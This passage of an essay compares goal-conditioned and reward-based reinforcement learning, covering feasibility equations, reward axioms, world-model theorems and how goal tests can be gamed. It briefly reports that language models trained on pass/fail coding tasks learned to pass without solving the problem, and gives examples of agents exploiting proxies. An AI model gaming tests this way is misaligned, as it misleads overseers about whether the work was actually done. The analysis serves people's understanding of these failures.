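The 2022 agent was a proof of principle. The 2025 paper removes that agent's explicit dependence on clock time and adds constraints to the theory. Its demonstrations take place in small grid worlds. In one, the agent visits two groups of target cells in turn while avoiding obstacles, even though its controls move it in the intended direction only 80 per cent of the time. In others, it collects items in the right order or runs four laps of a square hallway for food, a task neuroscientists have given to rats.

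In the most complex demonstration, the honey badger's journey, the badger moves in the intended direction 95 per cent of the time. The best plan the search finds succeeds with probability 0.3 and violates a constraint with probability 0.7. Knowing this before the badger sets out is useful, but a 70 per cent failure rate is poor when each step is so reliable.

One possible reason is that the badger fixes its sequence of goals in advance. Each policy can correct a wrong step on the way to its goal, but if the walk takes longer than expected, the badger can't decide halfway to go back to the lake. Ringstrom and Schrater leave it to future work to develop plans that respond to such surprises.

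In all of the 2025 demonstrations, the agent receives the model in advance, already divided into parts. The model includes the map, how the agent's water level changes, what each item does and which actions link one part to another. The agent doesn't have to learn any of this from camera images or other raw observations. This makes it difficult to compare with the learning agents in earlier sections. DreamerV2 failed to adapt because it had learned an outdated model, and an agent that starts with a correct model can't fail in that way.

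Ringstrom and colleagues addressed this in 2020 by separating the two problems. Their paper doesn't focus on learning, but they expected the theory's guarantees to hold for any learning algorithm that can compute the right representations. In 2025, Ringstrom and Schrater suggested training neural networks to divide their world models into such parts. They doubt that networks trained on reward would find this division on their own. Both suggestions are reasonable, but neither shows how well the method works when the learned model contains errors, and the proofs don't cover that case.

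The 2025 paper doesn't compare its agents with reward-based ones on the same task either. Ringstrom and Schrater argue that direct comparisons are tricky because reward-based Bellman equations can't solve their problems efficiently. That may be true of a single table over all combinations of states, but a reward-based agent could divide the model into the same parts and search over the same stored policies. A test against such an agent would show how much of the advantage comes from giving up reward and how much from dividing the model.

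In an author's note, they add that they have checked all their results by computation and that the appendix proofs are under peer review. Ringstrom is an author of all three papers, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested the method independently.

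## Whether a goal escapes the problems of a reward

Ringstrom and Schrater's equation for the chance of success looks a lot like the Bellman equation they want to replace. If we can rewrite each equation as the other, then theorems about rewards also hold for goals. The third premise, that agents with goals avoid the problems of rewards, would then need other support.

### Writing a goal as a reward

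Goal-conditioned agents usually maximise the discounted probability of being in the goal state, (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = g). To turn this into a return, we can pay the agent for each action in proportion to the chance that it leads straight to the goal:

r_g(s, a) = (1 − γ) P(s′ = g | s, a)

The average of this reward at step t, over all the states the agent may be in and the actions it may take there, is (1 − γ) P(sₜ₊₁ = g). The discounted return is therefore

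J = (1 − γ) [ P(s₁ = g) + γ P(s₂ = g) + γ² P(s₃ = g) + … ]

Multiplying J by γ gives every term of the original objective except the one for t = 0, so

discounted probability of the goal = (1 − γ) P(s₀ = g) + γJ

The agent can't influence where it starts, so any policy that maximises one side maximises the other. In the corridor, a robot that walks from cell 5 to cell 8 and stays there collects 0.1 on its third step and every later step. That gives J = 0.1 × (0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.81, so γJ = 0.73, the same score as before.

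Papers define the reward slightly differently. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) uses the reward above, *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) multiplies it by a further γ, and *A Single Goal is All You Need* gives a reward of 1 for being in the goal state. These choices only rescale the objective or shift it by a constant, so policies rank in the same order under all of them.

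The formula also shows why a goal can carry over when the dynamics change. Written as a table by state and command, r_g depends on the old dynamics, so a robot with swapped motors would learn the wrong commands from it, just as it did from the advantage table. A designer can avoid this by giving the agent a reward of 1 − γ whenever it arrives in cell 8, but other rewards can refer to outcomes too.

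### The feasibility equation as a Bellman equation

Here is the feasibility equation above the Bellman optimality equation:

κ(x) = max over a of [ f₁(x, a) + f₂(x, a) Σ P(x′ | x, a) κ(x′) ]

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The achievement function f₁ takes the place of the reward, and the continuation function f₂ takes the place of the discount. The only difference is that f₂ can vary between states and actions. For example, the loose floorboard in cell 7 acts as a discount of 0.9 that applies only there. Ringstrom and Schrater read their equation as logic, with addition meaning "or" and multiplication meaning "and", so the agent succeeds now, or it carries on and succeeds later. This reading is helpful, but it doesn't change the arithmetic.

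We can also go the other way and write a reward as a goal. Divide all the rewards by a constant so that they lie between 0 and 1, then set

f₁ = (1 − γ)R and f₂ = γ

The feasibility equation then gives κ = (1 − γ)V. One can picture a clock that stops with probability 1 − γ at each step. When it stops, the agent enters a lottery that it wins with probability R, and its goal is to win the lottery.

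Dividing the corridor's rewards of 4 and 2 by 4 gives 1 for the left exit and 0.5 for the right. A robot that walks left from cell 5 wins if the clock stops on the fifth step, which has a probability of 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.066. Walking right has half that probability of winning, 0.033. The ratio is two to one, as it was for the values of 2.62 and 1.31.

Nobody would design a task this way, but the conversion shows that any discounted problem with bounded rewards, including one with a badly chosen proxy, is also a feasibility problem. Using the feasibility equation therefore can't by itself protect a designer from a bad proxy.

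Ringstrom and Schrater could accept all this and reply that the advantage comes from what the agent stores and reuses. The number κ discards as much information as a value does, but their agent also records where and when each policy ends, and it can join these records into longer plans.

A similar reply can be made for agents that learn. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that when a value is a probability, any method for estimating probabilities can also estimate values. *PRTS* (2026) still relies on this, using contrastive learning to avoid the errors that arise when an agent trains its estimates on other estimates.

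This is a good reply, and the earlier experiments support parts of it. Hindsight relabelling and the midpoint rule both use structure that an arbitrary reward function doesn't have. But the reply changes the third premise. The agent now uses a reward from a convenient family instead of doing without one, and the benefit comes from learning and planning methods that suit this family.

### Which aims a reward can express

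A single goal state is a special case of a reward function, so it can't express anything that a reward function can't.

Bowling and colleagues treat an aim as a set of preferences between histories, which are complete records of what the agent observed and did, and between lotteries over histories. They prove that a reward function can represent these preferences exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms:

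| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Speed and courtesy can't be compared |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Van over bicycle, bicycle over walking, walking over van |
| Independence | Mixing both options with the same chance of a third leaves their order unchanged | A limit on the average risk |
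| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | No gain justifies any chance of an accident |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step | Turn left in one room and right in the other |

The first four are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They guarantee that each whole history has a utility, u, and that the agent should prefer lotteries with a higher average utility. One could already pay the agent the change in utility at each step, but the payment might depend on everything that had happened so far. The fifth axiom makes the reward Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest step t:

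u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Here h is the rest of the history. The discount γ(t) may vary from step to step, so the feasibility equation fits within this version of the reward hypothesis.

The example for the fifth axiom comes from a 2021 paper by Abel and others. A robot passes through two rooms, and its designer wants it to turn left in one and right in the other, in either order. Any reward that makes both of these policies optimal makes both turns optimal in each room, so it also makes turning left in both rooms optimal, which the designer rejects. The problem goes away if the state includes the robot's memory of its last turn.

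Limits on averages cause a different problem. In this version of an example from Bowling and colleagues, a fast route earns a courier 1 and has a safety score of −1, while a slow route earns 0 and has a safety score of 1. The firm wants to earn as much as possible without the average safety score being negative. It therefore prefers tossing a coin between the routes (earnings 0.5, safety 0) to always going fast, which breaks the rule.

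Suppose roadworks force the courier onto the slow route half the time, whatever the plan. The coin-tosser then earns 0.25 with a safety score of 0.5, and the fast driver earns 0.5 with a safety score of 0. Both obey the rule, so the firm prefers the fast driver. Adding the same chance of the slow route to both plans has reversed the firm's preference, which violates independence.

Ringstrom's constraints don't have this problem, because breaking one counts as a failure and the agent maximises only the probability of success. For the same reason, that probability can't express a limit on average risk.

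In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2023) require a reward function to rank all policies correctly, not just put the best one first, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. If the designer only wants one particular deterministic policy to be optimal, some reward always achieves that. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can represent a combination of several objectives only if the combination is a weighted sum.

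Many sensible combinations aren't weighted sums. A courier serving two villages might aim to make the worse-served one as well off as possible. If one village has a larger weight, the best policy under the weighted sum is to deliver only there. If the weights are equal, neglecting one village scores as well as serving both, so no choice of weights makes an even split the only best policy.

A strict order of priority usually can't be expressed as a single score either. Ringstrom's agent ranks routes by their probability of success and uses time only to break ties, so it prefers a certain route of 5,000 steps to a five-step route that succeeds with probability 0.999. A designer could reproduce this choice with one score by subtracting a small penalty c per step from the probability of success, but c would have to be below about 0.001/4,995, or two ten-millionths. Even then, the score would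 favour the five-step route if the certain route were long enough. So the complete agent isn't quite a reward maximiser, although this is because of the tie-break and not because it has a goal.

Reward functions also cannot express some attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. An agent that dislikes variation enough will choose the opposite of what it received, so that its total is always 1. This requires remembering what it received, so no reward that depends only on the current state can produce the behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, none of the standard formulas for risk aversion can be applied to the return by rewriting the reward.

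The last class of tasks concerns what the agent could have done, as in "you should always be able to return to the start". Two robots may walk the same path while only one could still turn back. An agent that has stored feasibilities, in this case its chance of getting back from every state, can refuse to enter any state where that chance is below 1. A reward-based agent could use the same table as a filter, and either agent would have to recompute it if a wall appeared.

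*Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) argues that an agent may take a long time to discover that notes are useful. When the current observation doesn't contain all the relevant information, it helps the agent to arrange its surroundings, as a man with Alzheimer's disease does when he writes addresses in a notebook. But writing a note brings no immediate reward, and Bellman updates treat the missing information as noise.

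Harutyunyan and colleagues want a second principle besides reward. They call it coherence, meaning a good fit between agent and environment. They accept that note-taking should eventually raise the reward. A signal that arrives only at the goal gives the note no more credit than a reward does, so the note-taking example doesn't favour goals over rewards.

### What a single goal state leaves out

A goal state is a much narrower instruction than a reward function can be, partly because it can't express degrees of success. If the goal is delivery by 17:00, a driver who can't arrive before 17:01 has a feasibility of 0 whatever they do, the same as a driver who throws the parcel away. Ringstrom's agent stops as soon as its goal is out of reach. A reward that fell slightly with each minute of delay would still give the driver a reason to deliver the parcel.

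Some aims also have no end point. A heating system has to keep a room at 20 degrees, not just reach that temperature once. The discounted probability of being in the goal state gives credit for staying there, but the feasibility equation ends the task on arrival. A designer could set a new goal each minute, or make a whole day at the right temperature the goal, but then a day with one bad minute would count as the same failure as a day with a hundred.

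Trade-offs are a more common difficulty. If a faster route to the customer uses twice as much fuel, the goal "parcel delivered" gives no reason to choose the slower route that saves fuel. The designer can add a fuel limit, but then a plan that exceeds it by even one litre is rejected, and there is still no reason to save fuel below the limit.

The goal also leaves out side effects. If two routes to cell 8 take the same time, they satisfy the goal equally well, even if the robot knocks over a vase on one of them. A constraint against breaking vases helps only if the designer thought of vases, and Alice would have needed a constraint against lava just as she needed a penalty for it.

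The designer can close each of these gaps with more goals, limits and deadlines. But the designer then has to choose the limits, and a limit that suited one building may not suit the next.

### When the goal test misses the aim

An agent also needs a way to tell whether it has reached its goal. It may check a sensor, compare what it sees with a picture of the goal, or use a neural network trained to recognise success. Any of these tests can pass when the agent has not done what the designer wanted, so a goal test is a proxy, as a reward is.

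The courier firm could replace its fee with the goal "parcel scanned at the address". While the lobbies are locked, this goal is harmless, as the fee was. Handing the parcel over works with probability 0.9, because the customer may be out. Once the lobbies are unlocked, leaving the parcel there works every time, so a driver who maximises the chance of success will use the lobby, as the driver who maximised the fee did.

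Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved that almost every proxy is hackable. Their theorem also applies to goal tests, because the discounted goal objective is a return.

A goal can still cause problems under heavy optimisation, even though the probability of reaching it can't exceed 1. That ceiling limits how much the agent can gain, but an agent that has reached 0.99 can still improve. A driver might stay at the door for an hour, scanning the parcel again and again, to raise the chance of a recorded scan from 0.99 to 0.999.

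The designer could tell the driver to accept any plan above 0.95. That removes the pressure to keep scanning, but the driver still needs a rule for choosing among the acceptable plans. If the rule is "take the quickest", the driver leaves the parcel in the lobby.

Pictures and learned tests also have weaknesses. In a goal image of 10,000 pixels, a robot arm might cover 2,000 and the cube it should move only 100. If the arm is in the right place but the cube has not moved, at most about 200 pixels are wrong, so a test that accepts a 95 per cent match will pass.

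Contrastive learners evaluate states by what tends to follow them, not by comparing pixels. But the arm's position is still part of the goal, so they may learn to match it even when the designer cares only about the cube.

If the test for success is learned, even rare errors matter because the agent searches for states that pass. Suppose the test wrongly accepts one unfinished state in 10,000, and the agent can reach a million unfinished states. About 100 of those states would pass, and the agent needs only one that is easier to reach than the actual goal.

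Coding tasks for language models are often graded pass or fail, which is effectively a goal test. In recent experiments, the models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained learned to pass without solving the problem. A grader that checks only whether the model has finished is as vulnerable to this as one that keeps a running score.

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal even when the test is correct. The CoinRun agents did this when the goal was unstated, but supplying the goal as an input doesn't rule it out. If the station was always at the right-hand exit when the instruction "go to the charging station" was given, a network could learn to go right whenever it receives that instruction.

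Training on many goals should reduce the risk. Relabelling turns every state the robot reaches into the goal of some attempt, so the robot practises telling cell 8 from cell 9. This is similar to putting the coin in random places. But when a person gives the goal in words instead of as a state, the agent also has to learn which states the words refer to, and relabelled attempts don't teach it that.

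Goals do have one practical advantage over a reward that the agent used only in training. If the firm notices the parcels in the lobbies, it can give a goal-conditioned agent a better goal without retraining it. A zero-shot agent can switch to a better reward in the same way, but both fixes depend on someone noticing the problem.

### Agents that reach many goals know the dynamics

Some learning agents reach goals without building an explicit model of the world. A theorem from 2025 shows that such agents, if sufficiently capable, must still have an implicit model, so they have something to update when the world changes.

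*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" is used for many things, including learned simulators and video generators. In *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the term means an estimate of the dynamics, P(s′ | s, a), with bounded error. The agent in that paper receives goals such as "reach this state eventually" or "reach it on the next step", as well as sequences of goals and choices between sequences. A goal's depth n is the number of subgoals the agent must achieve in sequence. The agent is competent at depth n if its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

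They prove that anyone who can observe the choices of such an agent can work out the dynamics from them, with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

where P is the true probability of the transition. If a step succeeds with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 for goals of depth 101 and 0.02 for depth 1,001.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Close both exits of the corridor and put the robot in cell 3. In cell 5 the floor is slippery, so the command "right" sometimes leaves the robot where it is. The robot receives a goal that it can meet in two ways:

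- step left first, then try "right" in cell 5 ten times and succeed at most k times
- step right first, then try "right" in cell 5 ten times and succeed more than k times

The robot can't affect how often the attempts succeed, so it should pick the more probable alternative. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, the chance of at most seven successes is 0.32, and the chance of at most eight is 0.62. A perfect agent therefore steps right when k is 7 and left when k is 8. Someone who sees only these first steps can infer that each attempt has about a 0.8 probability of success.

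The theorem requires goals with more than one stage. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal for immediate outcomes but has no skill at longer tasks may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply. The recovered model still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny. The theorem also shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

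The original proof assumes that the agent never acts at random and observes the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, δ has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin for its first step wins half the bets, which is at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent only at goals with two alternatives, like the bet above, and not at goals with a huge number of them.

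### Reading the model out of stored values

Most trained agents have never seen goals as elaborate as these bets. Letcher, Richardson and Foerster, in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, a draft with some experiments still to be done, recover the dynamics from an agent's value estimates instead. For each goal g, the value of taking action a in state s is

Q_g(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) m_g(s′)

where m_g(s′) is the reward on arriving in s′ plus the discounted value from there. An agent normally uses P to compute Q. If Q and m_g are known, we can solve for P.

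For example, suppose that under some goal, arriving in cell 6 is worth 1 and remaining in cell 5 is worth 0.5. If these are the only two outcomes of pressing "right" in cell 5, and the stored value of that action is 0.9, then p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.9, where p is the probability that the command works, so p = 0.8. More possible outcomes require more equations, and each additional goal supplies one. Letcher and colleagues prove that exact values for suitably varied goals are almost always enough to determine the probabilities if there are as many goals as states. If each action in a given state always has the same outcome, a single goal is usually enough, though it may not be if its reward is zero nearly everywhere, as it is when the goal is simply to reach one state.

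Letcher and colleagues tried this on a small grid by forbidding a cell after training. With a model recovered from 40 goals, the agent planned the shortest route that avoided the forbidden cell. With 35 goals the plan was not the best, and with 30 it was dangerous. The method is meant for adapting an existing agent to new goals or safety rules, and the researchers don't recommend it for someone who can simply learn a model from new experience. A person using it would need to check that the goals were varied enough.

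### When the world departs from the model

In that test, the forbidden cell was a new rule in an unchanged grid. If someone had built a wall instead, the recovered model would still have shown the old passage as open. Richens and colleagues likewise assume that the transition probabilities never change.

Their theorem nevertheless limits how well one policy can handle changed dynamics. Suppose the floor in cell 5 worsens so that "right" works with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8. At depth 101 with δ = 0.1, a competent agent's choices must give an estimate of this probability within 0.06 of 0.8 on the old floor and within 0.08 of 0.5 on the new one. No number is that close to both, so no single policy can be competent on both floors.

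Giving the robot a memory doesn't remove the problem, because it takes its first step before it has seen how the new floor behaves. It has to be told about the change or have a chance to explore. This requirement and the lower bound on the computation needed to adjust to a small change both apply to a goal-conditioned agent as much as to one that computes values from rewards.

Skill at new goals isn't good evidence of skill in new environments, either. Richens and Everitt (2024) showed that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Richens and colleagues combine this earlier result with their own theorem and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

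For example, a charging station might have an indicator lamp that is on whenever current flows. A robot can learn to reach "lamp on" or "current flowing" without knowing which causes the other, because the two always occur together in its environment. If the bulb burns out, a robot that knows the current lights the lamp can still charge with the lamp off, but one that knows only that they occur together can't tell whether the station still works. The burnt-out bulb is a feature change, and the robot's goals would not have prepared it for that change.

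The theorem is of some help to the people in charge. If they can extract an agent's estimate of the dynamics, they can compare it with measurements from the new building before letting the agent act there. The methods for extracting these estimates have so far been tested only on small problems.

### Who chooses among the goals

An agent that can reach many goals still has to decide which to pursue. Ringstrom proposes using empowerment to decide, but empowerment, like a reward, is a number to maximise. A person could choose the goal instead, but a robot that works alone for a day will meet conflicts that nobody settled in advance.

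Suppose one route delivers a box of medicine with probability 0.6, and another delivers a letter with probability 0.9. Because the letter is more likely to arrive, the owner has to say how much more the medicine matters, not just that it matters more. If delivering the letter for certain is as good as a 50 per cent chance of delivering the medicine, the medicine is worth two letters. The routes score 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the robot should take the medicine route.

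If the owner's choices between uncertain goals satisfy the first four axioms, the owner has a scale of preference, called a utility function, whether or not anyone writes it down. An owner without such a scale must violate at least one of the axioms, which has its own consequences.

Without continuity, the robot can follow a strict order of priority, with medicine always first. It would then choose a plan with a 50.1 per cent chance of delivering the medicine and no chance of delivering the letter over one with a 50 per cent chance of delivering the medicine and a 100 per cent chance of delivering the letter. Few owners would want this, except perhaps where the first priority is something like not injuring anyone.

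Giving up completeness may be easier to defend. Abel and colleagues mention the view that values such as happiness and justice can't be measured on the same scale, but a reward function has to put them on one. A robot could keep several goals unranked and ask a person whenever they conflict. If nobody answers in time, it still has to choose, by a coin toss or a default rule.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) builds preference into the goal itself by defining a goal as an ordering of probability distributions over experiences. A hungry rat, for example, prefers patterns of movement that are likely to lead to food, and treats two routes as equivalent if they are equally likely to do so. Amir and colleagues doubt that rewards can express every meaningful goal, and their definition allows orderings that break Bowling's axioms. But if an ordering satisfies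 all five axioms, a reward function can represent it exactly.

A scale over goals can still be much easier to write than an ordinary reward function. A robot with ten delivery points needs ten weights rather than a number for every position, battery level and load. The owner can also change a weight without the robot having to relearn its routes.

The weights can still lead to the wrong behavior if the owner treats a means as an end. Suppose the owner gives 2 points for each delivery and 3 for each visit to the charger, so that the robot doesn't neglect its battery. In the old building the charger is far away, and the robot goes there once a day. In the new building it is next to the depot, and the robot can earn more by visiting it every minute than by making deliveries.
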